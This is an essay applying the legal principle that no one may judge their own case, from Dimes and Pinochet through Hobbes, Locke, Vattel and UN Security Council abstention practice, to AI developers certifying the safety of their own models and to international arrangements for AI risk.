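# The Rule Against Judging One's Own Case and International Arrangements for AI Risk

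## What is the rule against judging one's own case, and where does it meet AI risk?

The rule against judging one's own case is the principle of fair procedure that no one may judge a case in which they have a stake. Lawyers usually cite it in Latin, as *nemo iudex in causa sua*, but a plain English name is the own-case rule. Common-law countries treat it as one half of natural justice, along with the duty to hear a person before condemning them. The rule developed in the courts, but many decisions made elsewhere are much like judging, including some newer ones about dangerous AI systems.

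Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced one such decision on 1 September 2026. Its new model came in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Before release, Anthropic had to judge how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

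Anthropic set both thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), dated the month before, lists a revision of the one for novel weapons. Anthropic's staff also ran most of the tests. Outside researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead studied how far the model could automate AI research. An outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, reviewed the public evidence and agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It still raised concerns, because the finding relied on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons, and it found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check the finding. In November Anthropic reached the same finding about the next model, Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November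 finding but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The same company wrote the standard, tested its own product against it and announced that the product had passed, and it earns money when the product passes. A lawyer would recognise this pattern, and would not much care that the result was probably right or that the people who reached it were honest. In the leading English cases, the higher court threw out the decision even though nobody had shown that the judge was dishonest. It is harder to say whether a rule made for judges applies to a company assessing its own product, and the answer depends on what the rule is.

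### From Justinian to Pinochet

In the sixth-century Code of the emperor Justinian, provision 3.5.1 appears under the heading *Ne quis in sua causa iudicet vel sibi ius dicat* ("let no one judge in his own cause or administer the law to himself"). The idea may have started as a rule of evidence. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, reports an editor's note that the older Theodosian Code seems to derive it from the rule that a man may not testify on his own behalf. A narrower version of the maxim, *nemo potest esse simul actor et iudex*, means that no one can be litigant and judge at the same time.

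English lawyers came to the rule through particular cases. *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"* (Orth, 2023) begins with a manor's custom that Sir Thomas Littleton described in the fifteenth century. When cattle strayed onto the lord's land, he could seize them and keep them until their owner paid whatever damages the lord chose to name. Littleton said this was against reason, because a lord who had lost a halfpenny could demand a hundred pounds.

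*Dr Bonham's Case* (1610) applied the same reasoning to an expert regulator. Parliament had given the London college of physicians power to punish people who practised medicine without a licence, and the college had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham. Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the college could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. Its officers summoned the accused and passed sentence, and the college kept half of the fine. Coke also wrote that an Act of Parliament against "common right and reason" was void, which would have prevented any legislature from overriding the own-case rule. Blackstone rejected that claim in the following century, and it did not survive in England. Orth explains that if Parliament makes a man judge of his own causes in clear enough words, no English court can stop it. American courts instead protected the rule through the Constitution. In *Tumey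 v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction by a mayor who tried alcohol offences and took a share of each fine on top of his salary. It treated the right to an impartial judge as part of constitutional due process, which ordinary legislation cannot remove.

The classic case on a judge's financial interest is *William Dimes v The Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852). Dimes had bought a manor, claimed land that the canal ran across, and put a bar over the water. The canal company sued. The Vice-Chancellor ruled for the company, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld the ruling on appeal. Cottenham owned several thousand pounds' worth of the company's shares. Dimes had not known this, and Cottenham, by a later judge's account, had forgotten it. The House of Lords reversed Cottenham's decree. Lord Campbell said that no one could suppose the shares had influenced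 Cottenham "in the remotest degree", but that this made no difference, because the maxim applies when the judge has an interest in the case as well as when he is a party to it. In a less quoted part of the decision, the Lords held that Cottenham's shares did not invalidate the Vice-Chancellor's ruling, since the Vice-Chancellor was subordinate to the Lord Chancellor but not dependent on him.

*R v Sussex Justices* (1924) was a much smaller case, which Monaghan (2025) recounts in detail in *Lord Hewart*. In August 1923 a Mr McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar carrying a Mr and Mrs Whitworth. The Whitworths hired a Hastings law firm to claim damages from him, and the police separately prosecuted him for dangerous driving. The deputy clerk, who was the magistrates' legal adviser in the criminal case, was a partner in the firm the Whitworths had hired. He went with the magistrates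 when they withdrew to consider their verdict, but he said nothing about the case and they asked him nothing. They convicted McCarthy and fined him £10.

Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted all of that and quashed the conviction, because justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". The clerk's two roles made him unfit, because he could not properly have advised the magistrates if they had asked. McCarthy's case extended the rule to people other than the judge, and to situations where nobody had actually influenced the decision.

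The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *In re Pinochet* (1999), which lawyers call *Pinochet (No 2)*. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London in October 1998, on warrants issued at Spain's request. In an earlier decision, on 25 November 1998, five Law Lords held by three to two that a former head of state had no immunity from arrest and extradition for the crimes alleged. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue for that result. Lord Hoffmann, who was in the majority, was the unpaid chairman of a charity that Amnesty wholly controlled, and no one had told Pinochet's lawyers.

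Five other Law Lords set the decision aside on 17 December and ordered a new hearing. Hoffmann took no part in running Amnesty, so he was not a party, and he had no money at stake. Until then, only an interest in money or property had been enough to remove a judge without further inquiry. Lord Browne-Wilkinson saw no reason in principle for that limit. He reasoned that a judge's interest in a civil suit is usually financial because most civil suits are about economic interests. But when a case is about promoting a cause, a judge who promotes that cause together with one of the parties is also judging his own case. The holding was narrow, and a judge who merely supports a charity can still hear cases about charities. It relied on three facts: Amnesty was a party, it had joined to argue for a particular result, and Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity that shared its aims.

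### What counts as a stake

These cases involve four different connections between a judge and the dispute, which Vermeule arranges roughly as rings around a core. At the core, the judge is a named party, like Littleton's lord with his neighbour's cow. In the next ring, the judge is not a party but stands to gain or lose money, as Cottenham did. In the third, the judge has ties to a friend, relative, client or organisation with a stake. In the outermost ring, the judge may have no real interest, and the only problem is that a sensible observer would suspect one.

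A judge who is a party to the case, or who has a financial or proprietary interest in its outcome, is automatically disqualified, whether or not the interest swayed the judge or was likely to. *Pinochet (No 2)* extended the rule to judges who have an active role in an organisation that is promoting the same cause as a party to the case. The party on the other side can waive the objection, but only if the judge has disclosed the interest.

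Other ties do not disqualify a judge by themselves. Lord Browne-Wilkinson remarked that a judge who favours a friend is not, strictly speaking, judging his own cause, because the benefit goes to someone else. Lord Hoffmann's wife had worked for Amnesty since 1977, and he had helped it raise money for a new building. The Law Lords disregarded both facts, because these would have mattered only if Pinochet had needed to show a danger of bias.

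For ties of this sort, courts ask whether the judge appears biased, but they have disagreed about whose view counts. In 1999 English courts asked whether they themselves saw a "real danger" of bias, while Australian courts asked whether a fair-minded and informed member of the public would reasonably suspect it. The House of Lords moved close to the Australian view in *Porter v Magill* (2002), and English courts now ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. American federal law requires recusal, a judge's withdrawal from the case, whenever the judge's impartiality "might reasonably be questioned".

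None of these tests requires proof of actual bias. This helps outsiders, who can find out about a shareholding or a directorship far more easily than they can find out what someone was thinking. Browne-Wilkinson and his colleagues did not investigate what Hoffmann had said to the other judges in private.

Independence and impartiality are distinct, though people often use the words as synonyms. Petrova Georgieva (2015), in *El principio Nemo iudex in causa sua ante los tribunales internacionales*, traces both to the own-case rule, because both make the judge a genuine third party in the dispute. Independence means freedom from outside pressure and control, especially political control, and impartiality means having no side in the dispute. She concedes that they are hard to tell apart, and some scholars treat impartiality as one part of independence.

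In practice, a judge can have independence or impartiality without the other. Cottenham was as senior and secure as an English judge could be, but he held shares in one of the parties. A junior official with no interest in a case may still be influenced by what the minister who can dismiss him wants. England has protected its senior judges from dismissal by the Crown since 1701, and such protection helps with the official's problem but not with Cottenham's. Article 10 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes both qualities in the right to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal".

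### Who decides about dangerous AI

Five groups have a part in decisions about AI risk. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models. They have the models, the test data and the revenue. Their home governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, have citizens to protect but also an economic and military interest in their own companies' success. Some governments run a national AI institute, a public body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outside auditors examine a developer's safety claims with access to information the public does not have. The fifth group is the states without a frontier developer, which is nearly all of them. A badly misjudged model would harm their people as it would anyone else, yet these states have the least say in how models are judged.

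"Approving a model" sounds like a single act. It takes at least five decisions, and nothing requires the same person to make them all.

1. Writing the threshold. Somebody has to fix the level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, or must not build or release the model. Developers set most of these risk thresholds in a safety framework, a document that each company writes and publishes for itself. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Lawyers disagree about whether the own-case rule reaches the writing of rules at all.

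2. Choosing and running the test. Small choices matter here. In one test of Mythos 5.1, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The LessWrong reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. They worried that a larger budget might have brought out more ability, and they asked Anthropic to try one or to show why it would make no difference.

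3. Interpreting the result. A score does not explain itself. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored inside the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, on the grounds that the test appeared too easy to be informative and used simulated people as targets. Those may be perfectly good reasons, but somebody had to decide that they outweighed the number. Interpretation can also go against the developer. In the same document Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after recent incidents in its cybersecurity testing.

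4. Certifying the model. This is the formal finding that the model meets the applicable threshold, so that release can go ahead. When the developer makes that finding about its own model, it is self-certification.

5. Hearing a challenge. Someone may say that the threshold was wrong, the test weak or the reading of it too generous, and someone else has to rule on the complaint. Even courts find this awkward at the top of the ladder. No court stood above the House of Lords in 1998, so Pinochet had to ask the House to undo its own order, and the best it could offer him was five different judges. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had a web forum, where Anthropic was free to answer them or not.

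## Why did Hobbes and Locke reject judging one's own cause, and does the argument hold between states?

The judges in *Dimes* and *Sussex Justices* largely took the own-case rule for granted. Two seventeenth-century English philosophers, Thomas Hobbes in *Leviathan* (1651) and John Locke in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), gave reasons for it, because they thought it helped explain why people need governments. Both begin with a state of nature, in which people live without a common authority. When they quarrel, nobody else has the authority to settle the dispute, so each side has to judge its own case. Both philosophers thought this was a good reason to leave the state of nature, but they disagreed about what should replace it.

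### Bias, equality and trust

In chapters 14 and 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists nineteen "laws of nature", rules that anyone who wants to survive can work out by reasoning. He expects even people who are willing to keep these rules to disagree about whether somebody did a certain thing, and then about whether it was against the rules. Unless they agree to accept someone else's decision, they are "as far from peace as ever". So the sixteenth law is to submit disputes to an arbitrator. In the next two laws, he explains who is unfit to be one, giving three separate arguments in a few lines.

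The familiar argument is that people are biased in their own cases. Hobbes presumes that everyone acts for their own benefit, so a person judging their own case will favour themselves. Locke goes into more detail when he anticipates an objection to his own theory. He held that everyone in the state of nature has the right to punish wrongdoers, and he agreed that people would do it badly. Self-love makes them lenient with themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. He remarks that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. When the injury is to someone else, people do not care enough to judge it carefully. Without an established judge, it is also hard to convince people that they have made a mistake.

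The equality argument is Hobbes's own, and it does not depend on anyone being biased. Neither party ranks above the other, so if one may judge the dispute, fairness requires that the other may judge it too. There are then two judges and two verdicts, and the dispute remains unsettled. The fairness requirement follows from an earlier law on his list, that nobody making peace should keep a right they would not let everyone else keep.

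The trust argument is about the person who has to live with the verdict. Hobbes writes that a judge who stands to gain from one side's victory has taken a bribe, "though an unavoidable bribe", and that "no man can be obliged to trust him". The gain can be profit, honour or pleasure, and it need only arise "apparently", which in his day meant visibly. English courts did not automatically disqualify a judge over a tie like Lord Hoffmann's to Amnesty until *Pinochet (No 2)*, 348 years after Hobbes wrote.

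Vermeule cites these lines of Hobbes as a source of both accuracy and fairness arguments for the rule. The argument from bias is about accuracy, and the argument from equality is about fairness. The argument from trust doesn't fit either label well, because a verdict can be accurate and fair even if the loser has no good reason to believe it is.

### If the judge is honest and expert

The bias argument is much weaker against a judge who is honest and knows the subject better than anyone else, but it keeps some force. Most of the people Locke describes are sincere, yet self-love and anger still bias them, and sincere people are the least likely to notice. Locke also says that people fail to apply the law to their own cases for two separate reasons: their interests bias them, and they have not studied it. Expertise fixes only the second. The bias argument therefore fails completely only if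 the judge's interest has no effect at all, which outsiders can rarely determine.

Hobbes's equality argument applies even to honest parties, since he says that a party cannot be the judge even "if he were never so fit". Two honest people can disagree, and then somebody has to decide between them. Expertise is a stronger objection than honesty, because an expert can deny that the parties are equals. Hobbes answers in chapter 13 that nearly everyone thinks they are wiser than most other people, because they see their own wit close up and other people's from a distance. The parties would therefore also disagree about who the expert is. He adds that even if nature did make some people wiser, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone has to treat them as equals.

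That argument is about what people will accept, and it fails when both sides agree that one of them knows more. Patients usually agree that their surgeon knows more than they do, but few would defer to the surgeon's own finding that the operation went well.

The trust argument also applies to an honest expert. Lord Cottenham was an honest judge with an unavoidable bribe, and the other side had no way to know whether it had swayed him. But the argument has two limits. First, nobody can be *obliged* to trust an interested judge, but anyone may choose to, which is why English law lets the other side waive its objection once it knows about the interest. Second, people who can check a verdict for themselves do not need to trust whoever gave it. A mathematician may announce that their own proof is correct because other mathematicians can check it line by line. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's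 finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 in this way, because it relied partly on expert opinion.

### Who judges the sovereign?

Hobbes's solution is for everyone to hand over their right of governing themselves to one person or assembly, the sovereign. He argues that agreements alone are not enough, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The sovereign settles every dispute about law or fact and decides what peace and defence require.

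In Hobbes's account, nobody judges the sovereign. The subjects make their agreement with one another, and the sovereign promises them nothing. Hobbes argues that if some subjects accused the sovereign of breaking a promise and others denied it, there would again be no judge to decide between them, and they would be back to fighting. In chapter 29 he adds that putting the sovereign under the law means putting a judge over him. That judge would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, "and so continually without end".

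Hobbes says that anyone who holds public power, including a sovereign, also has private interests, and will mostly put them before the public interest when the two conflict. His answer is to align the two interests. He argues that a king is rich and secure only if his subjects are, so a king has less reason to cheat the public than the members of an assembly have. Even if the king behaves badly, Hobbes thinks the worst he can do is hardly noticeable compared with a civil war.

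Locke found this absurd. Absolute monarchs "are but men", and if the state of nature is unbearable because people judge their own cases there, it makes no sense to escape it by giving one man that freedom over everybody else. A subject whom the monarch injures has nobody to appeal to, so the two are still in the state of nature. The subject is even worse off than before, because people in the state of nature may at least defend what they think is theirs. Locke compares such subjects to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safety "to be devoured by lions".

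Locke's remedy is a settled law, a judge with no stake in the case, and a legislature whose members must obey the laws they pass. If people accuse the government of betraying their trust, the people as a whole decide, as anyone who appoints a trustee may dismiss him. If the ruler will not accept their judgment, he says, the only appeal left is to heaven, by which he means force, and the injured party must judge for himself when to use it. Hobbes would have pointed out that this returns them to the state of nature.

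The disagreement between Hobbes and Locke also applies to a strong international authority over AI. Suppose a body had the power to halt the training of a dangerous model in any country. If no one could overrule it, it would judge its own case whenever a state accused it of exceeding its mandate or favouring the members who fund it, which is what Locke objected to in kings. If each state could decide for itself whether an order was lawful, a state told to stop would find the order unlawful. Hobbes made the same objection to letting anyone but the sovereign judge their own case.

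Locke's solution is harder to apply between states than within one. The people can judge their king because they appointed him and are distinct from him, but an international authority gets its power from the same states it is supposed to judge.

Dividing the authority's powers would help somewhat. Hobbes thought that divided powers destroy each other, but many countries have since divided power between courts, legislatures and governments without collapsing, so he was at least too pessimistic. Locke supported separating those who make laws from those who carry them out, but he thought it almost impracticable to place a society's *force* in separate hands, because the two commands might act against each other. A body that only publishes findings avoids that difficulty and is much less dangerous than a king, but a powerful state can ignore it.

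### Are states in the same position as people?

Both philosophers thought that governments live in a state of nature with one another. Hobbes describes kings "in the state and posture of Gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Locke answers readers who doubted that a state of nature had ever existed by saying that the rulers of all independent countries are in one now. He adds that treaties bind states, but that states would leave the state of nature only by agreeing to form a single political community.

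Neither Hobbes nor Locke says that states need a common government as much as people do, though their arguments seem to imply it. Hobbes says that rulers keep up their subjects' industry even while they are hostile to each other, so the lack of a government over them does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without one. Locke thought that foreign affairs depend too much on what foreigners do for standing laws to direct them, so he left them largely to the prudence of those in charge.

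Emer de Vattel, the Swiss author of *The Law of Nations* (1758), turned this into a doctrine. He held that nations are free and equal, just as "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant". Each nation therefore has the exclusive right to judge what its own conscience requires. Other nations may ask it to behave differently, but they may force it only if they have what he calls a perfect right, meaning one they are entitled to enforce. When two nations are in dispute, each says justice is on its side, and neither they nor any other nation may pronounce judgment.

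Vattel starts from the same equality as Hobbes but reaches a different conclusion. Hobbes argues that if one party may judge, so may the other, and therefore both should submit to a third. Vattel lets each nation judge its own conduct, though its verdict doesn't bind any other nation. This works tolerably well for matters that concern only one nation, but less well for those that cross a border. Vattel says that a nation is mistress of its own actions only as long as they do not affect the perfect rights of others, and that all nations may use force against one that openly violates the laws of their natural society or directly attacks its safety. In a real dispute, the parties are likely to be disagreeing about whether a nation has done either of those things.

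Immanuel Kant rejected Vattel's position a generation later. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) he argues that those who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to leave the state of nature and enter a condition with public law and courts. Even if everyone were good and law-abiding, he says, each would still do what seemed right to them, and nobody would be secure against others acting on their own opinions. He applies this argument to states as well as individuals. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he had called Vattel and two earlier jurists, Grotius and Pufendorf, "sorry comforters", because their rules had no legal force over states without a common authority.

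Kant made the strongest case for leaving the state of nature, but he was much more cautious about the remedy. He thought a world republic was right in theory, but states did not want one, so he settled for a voluntary federation that had no power to coerce its members and that they could leave. He did not propose a court that states would have to obey.

The best reason for leaving states without a common judge is that they do not resemble Hobbes's individuals. Hobbes argues that people are equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, replied in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states are far less fragile. A state never has to sleep, and a single attack rarely destroys it. States can therefore survive without a common judge while they build up customs and institutions. *Leviathan* itself supports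 this view. Hobbes says that someone who openly breaks agreements cannot expect any alliance to accept him except by mistake, and that nobody lasts long without allies in a dangerous world. That would give states a reason to keep their word even with no one to enforce it. Vattel also warned against treating nations simply as large people, because the same rule can give different results when it applies to such different things.

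This is a good argument that states can do without a world government, but it gives one state little reason to believe another's verdict on itself. It also depends on the state being able to protect its people from what other states do. Bull recognised that nuclear weapons had put this in doubt, and the same worry applies to any danger that a state cannot keep outside its borders.

### Two AI powers and a third state

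Applying Hobbes's and Locke's arguments to AI takes some extrapolation. Suppose two rival states each have a frontier developer, and each government declares its own country's models safe. A third state has no frontier developer and had no part in either decision, but its people would suffer if either country's models helped someone release a pathogen.

According to the bias argument, each power will tend to be too easy on its own models and too hard on its rival's. It may also be careless about harm to the third state, as Locke thought people are about injuries to others. However, a government that approves a dangerous model puts its own citizens at risk, so it has a reason to be careful, much as Hobbes's king has a reason to keep his subjects prosperous. But that reason covers only the risks its citizens share with the third state's. The third state gets little of the profit or military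 advantage, which go to the power that built the model. How large the resulting bias would be is an empirical question that Hobbes's and Locke's arguments can't settle.

The equality argument is strongest between the two powers. If one may certify its own models, so may the other, and neither can object to the other's certificate merely because of who issued it. The arrangement works as long as each believes the other. If one stops believing, nobody can decide who is right, and distrust makes matters worse. Hobbes thought the most reasonable response to a neighbour one cannot trust is "anticipation", or gaining the upper hand first, which in AI would mean building faster.

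A power that accepted all of this might still refuse to let outsiders judge its models while its rival kept judging its own, and Hobbes would not blame it. He says the laws of nature always bind people to want peace, but people need not act on those laws until they are assured that others will too. Otherwise, someone who keeps his promises when nobody else does makes himself prey to others. So the argument supports both powers submitting to outside judgment together, but it gives neither much reason to go first.

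Equality gives the third state a claim to an equal say in who decides, but it does not make that state the right judge either. The third state is also a party, since its people bear the risk, and it may be an ally of one of the powers or want cheap access to the other's models. If it also judged, there would be three verdicts from interested parties instead of two.

The trust argument helps the third state most. Each power visibly gains from its own finding, so the third state has no obligation to believe either of them and does not have to show that any test was faulty. It could make this objection even if both governments were honest and both findings were correct. But it lacks a remedy. Pinochet's objection got the first decision set aside, while the third state's would leave both models in use. Banning them at home would not keep out a pathogen made with one of them elsewhere. Under Vattel's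 rules, the third state could ask the two powers to take more care, but it could use force only once one of them had violated its rights, and by then the harm might already have happened. Kant's condition fits its position better, because it cannot avoid living alongside both powers.

The third state could make a more modest request, that outside witnesses be allowed to test the models. Under Hobbes's nineteenth law, a judge in a dispute about facts must not believe one party over the other and, if there is no other evidence, must rely on a third witness, or "a third and fourth; or more". Much of the disagreement about an AI model is about facts, such as whether it can help a novice make a weapon. Outside tests would not give the third state a judge, but they would give it some evidence that did not come from either power, and neither power would have to accept a sovereign first.

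## Has international law applied the rule to states and political bodies?

Governments that will not go to court have sometimes let a council of governments settle their dispute. The disputing governments may have seats on that council, so a rule is needed on whether they can vote. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which sat in The Hague during the League of Nations era, had to answer that question in 1925, in a dispute over the former Ottoman province of Mosul.

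### The Mosul opinion

British troops had occupied most of Mosul province around the end of the First World War. At the peace conference in Lausanne in 1922 and 1923, Britain, which ran Iraq under a League mandate, wanted the province for Iraq, and Turkey wanted it back. Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, proposed that the League decide. Ismet Pasha, for Turkey, refused to let the fate of such a large region depend on arbitration. Article 3(2) of the Treaty of Lausanne gave the two governments nine months to fix the frontier "in friendly arrangement". If they failed, "the dispute shall be referred to the Council of the League of Nations". The treaty did not say what the Council should do with the dispute.

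They failed, and in September 1924 the Council took up the dispute. Britain was a member of the Council. Turkey did not belong to the League, but it sat with the Council for this case. A year later, Britain still thought the Council was there to arbitrate, while Turkey thought it could only help the two governments agree. The Council therefore asked the Court two questions. The first was whether the Council's decision would be an arbitral award, a recommendation or simple mediation. The second was whether the decision had to be unanimous and whether the parties could vote on it.

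The second question mattered as much as the first because the Council normally acted by unanimity. If the parties' votes counted, either of them could block any frontier it disliked. The correspondence printed with the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 12* shows that the Court looked for precedents. The Court's Registrar asked the League for a list of earlier Council decisions, with a note of whether the parties had voted. The League's secretariat promised a list but warned that each decision stood on its own and that they would be hard to group.

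Turkey declined to appear, saying the questions were political. Ten judges, including a former British Lord Chancellor but no Turkish judge, gave their answer on 21 November 1925. The United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012) sets out their reasoning, which was roughly as follows.

1. The purpose of Article 3 was to lay down a frontier, and a frontier has to be definite. If the parties could not agree on one, only a third party's decision could produce it. The Council's decision would therefore bind them. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, let the Council only recommend solutions to disputes, but nothing stopped two states from agreeing in advance to treat a recommendation as binding.
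2. The Covenant required unanimity unless it expressly said otherwise, and no exception covered this case. Other articles of the Treaty of Lausanne provided for majority votes, so its drafters knew how to ask for one.
3. When the Council made recommendations about a dispute, Article 15 of the Covenant left the parties' votes out of the count. The Court did the same for a binding decision, because counting those votes would give each party a veto and defeat the purpose of Article 3.

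The Court said that the parties could join the discussion and even vote, but that their votes would not count towards unanimity. In support of not counting them, it cited the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit".

The Council then had to decide whether to adopt the opinion. Turkey's delegate, Munir Bey, said that this too required a unanimous vote, including the parties. He argued that the Council's members were only diplomats and politicians, who ought to stand up for their own countries instead of judging other people. The Spectator (1925) reported that the British delegate did not vote, and that Munir Bey voted "ostentatiously" but nobody counted his vote. The Council thus adopted the opinion by applying the opinion's own rule that the parties' votes do not count.

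Eight days later the League Council gave Mosul to Iraq, on condition that Britain extend its treaty with Iraq for up to 25 years. Turkey accepted almost the same line in a treaty with Britain in June 1926, so both parties eventually consented to the frontier.

### Is a council a court?

Hersch Lauterpacht, one of the leading international lawyers of the twentieth century, praised the Court's determination in the opinion to fulfill the Covenant's purpose. He also called the result a "bold piece of judicial legislation" and admitted that it departed from the letter of the text.

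Valentin Jeutner quotes that remark against the Court in *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019). One of his objections is that Curzon told the conference on 23 January 1923 that the League's decision would have to be unanimous, so none could be reached without Turkey's consent. Jeutner finds no sign that anyone later withdrew that assurance. If he is right, the Court took away a veto that Britain had offered Turkey, which goes beyond filling a gap in the treaty.

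Jeutner's other objection, which Munir Bey also made, is that the own-case rule exists to keep judges impartial, while the Council's members were political representatives dealing with a political dispute. If the rule applied to politics, he argues, nobody affected by a measure could ever vote on it, which would be absurd. He adds that the Council did not follow the Court's reasoning when Japan invaded China in 1931.

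The objection about Curzon's promise seems to be the stronger one. The argument from absurdity proves less, because being affected by a decision is much broader than being a named party to a dispute. Vermeule's rings separate the two, with the named party at the core. The Covenant also made this distinction, for a political body, six years before the Mosul opinion. And in 1925 the Council was drawing one frontier between two parties, not making general policy, which is close to what a court does. But the Covenant had not excluded the parties from a *binding* decision, so the Court took that step without its support.

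### The duty to abstain in the UN Charter

The founders of the United Nations wrote a version of the rule into the Charter. Article 27(3) gives the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) their veto by requiring their concurring votes for any non-procedural decision. The same sentence provides that, in certain decisions, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", a requirement lawyers call obligatory abstention.

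Britain and the United States invoked the own-case rule to argue that a member should not vote on its own dispute, even when the Council was considering force. The Soviet Union would not accept any weakening of the veto. They compromised on a duty to abstain that applies only when four conditions are met, which are listed in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*. The decision must not be procedural. It must fall under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, or Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. There must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it. Elected members have the same duty, but a permanent member gives up much more by abstaining because it forgoes its veto.

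The duty to abstain does not extend to Chapter VII, on threats to the peace. Under Chapter VI the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend a solution, while under Chapter VII it can impose sanctions and authorise force. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must therefore abstain when the Council votes on recommendations to it, but may veto sanctions or force against itself. The own-case rule would suggest the reverse, since a party has more reason to distort a judgment that can hurt it. The Charter's rule is also weaker than the Mosul opinion, which held that the parties' votes should not count in a decision that would bind them.

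### Eighty years of practice

Members tested the duty to abstain within weeks of the Council's first meeting. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon complained about British and French troops on their soil. Britain and France denied that there was a "dispute" but said they would abstain anyway, and the Council went ahead without ruling on whether there was one. This became the usual pattern. According to the United Nations' *Article 27*, an official record of practice under that article, the Council preferred to avoid such constitutional questions, and members who abstained did so without the Council telling them they had to.

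In 1951, Israel complained to the UN Security Council that Egypt was restricting shipping through the Suez Canal. Egypt said that five Council members (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States) had sent it similar complaints, so they were parties and could not be judges too. The five replied that only Egypt and Israel were parties, and that the Council was not a court and its members would inevitably have interests in the disputes before it. Turkey had been arguing since 1925 that a council was not a court. The five also pointed out that their abstention would paralyse the Council. This was true, because it needed seven votes and only six of its eleven members would have been left. Egypt drafted a request for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, but no member sponsored it, and all five voted.

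Only six countries have ever abstained in a way that acknowledged the duty to abstain: Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Argentina. The last was Argentina on 23 June 1960, when the Security Council voted on Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. No permanent member has done so since Britain in 1947, although the United States abstained "in the spirit of" the rule in 1978. Russia vetoed draft resolutions about its annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In 2022, only Norway said that Russia should have abstained, and it said so after the vote.

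### Has disuse ended the duty?

Security Council Report observed after the Crimea veto that obligatory abstentions "seem to have vanished under a tacit agreement". Lawyers call the lapse of a rule through disuse desuetude. There is a good argument that it has happened here, because the Council's practice has already changed how another part of the same sentence in Article 27(3) is read. The sentence requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes, but from early on the Council treated a voluntary abstention as sufficient. The International Court of Justice approved that reading in its *Namibia* opinion of 1971, because UN members had generally accepted it.

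States have not generally accepted that the duty to abstain has lapsed, as the desuetude argument requires. They raised the duty at least ten times before 1991, without success, and Libya raised it again in 1992 over the Lockerbie bombing, as did Australia in 2014 and Germany in 2023. States that voted anyway usually said that there was no dispute, or that the decision did not fall under Chapter VI. Both excuses presuppose that the rule exists, which also counts against desuetude. France came closest to denying the rule in 1976, after vetoing a draft about its referendum on the island of Mayotte. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, concludes that the duty is still legally valid, and that seems right, although nobody enforces it.

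Kato also proposes identifying the parties from the draft resolution the Council is voting on. Several governments would rather define the term in advance. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution on 27 March 2026 that would define "party to a dispute" and call on Council members to use the definition. They could cite the Pact for the Future, in which UN members called in September 2024 for full adherence to Article 27(3).

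Bhattacharjee (2026) makes the boldest recent argument in *The Judge Who Armed the War*. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the war in Sudan that the other fourteen Security Council members supported. Bhattacharjee argues that the draft belonged to Chapter VI because it urged and recommended but ordered nothing. Russia had complained that the draft bypassed Sudan's government, which makes sense as a complaint only under Chapter VI, since enforcement under Chapter VII does not need the government's consent. Bhattacharjee then argues that Russia's involvement in the war made it a party.

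The point about Chapter VI is persuasive, though Bhattacharjee concedes that it is open to challenge. Calling Russia a party is harder to defend. It moves the duty to abstain from Vermeule's core to his third ring, where a judge has ties to someone with a stake, and the five members of 1951 could easily have answered it. Many wars have several outside backers on the Council. If all of them had to abstain, the Council, which now has fifteen members, might not have the nine votes it needs for a decision.

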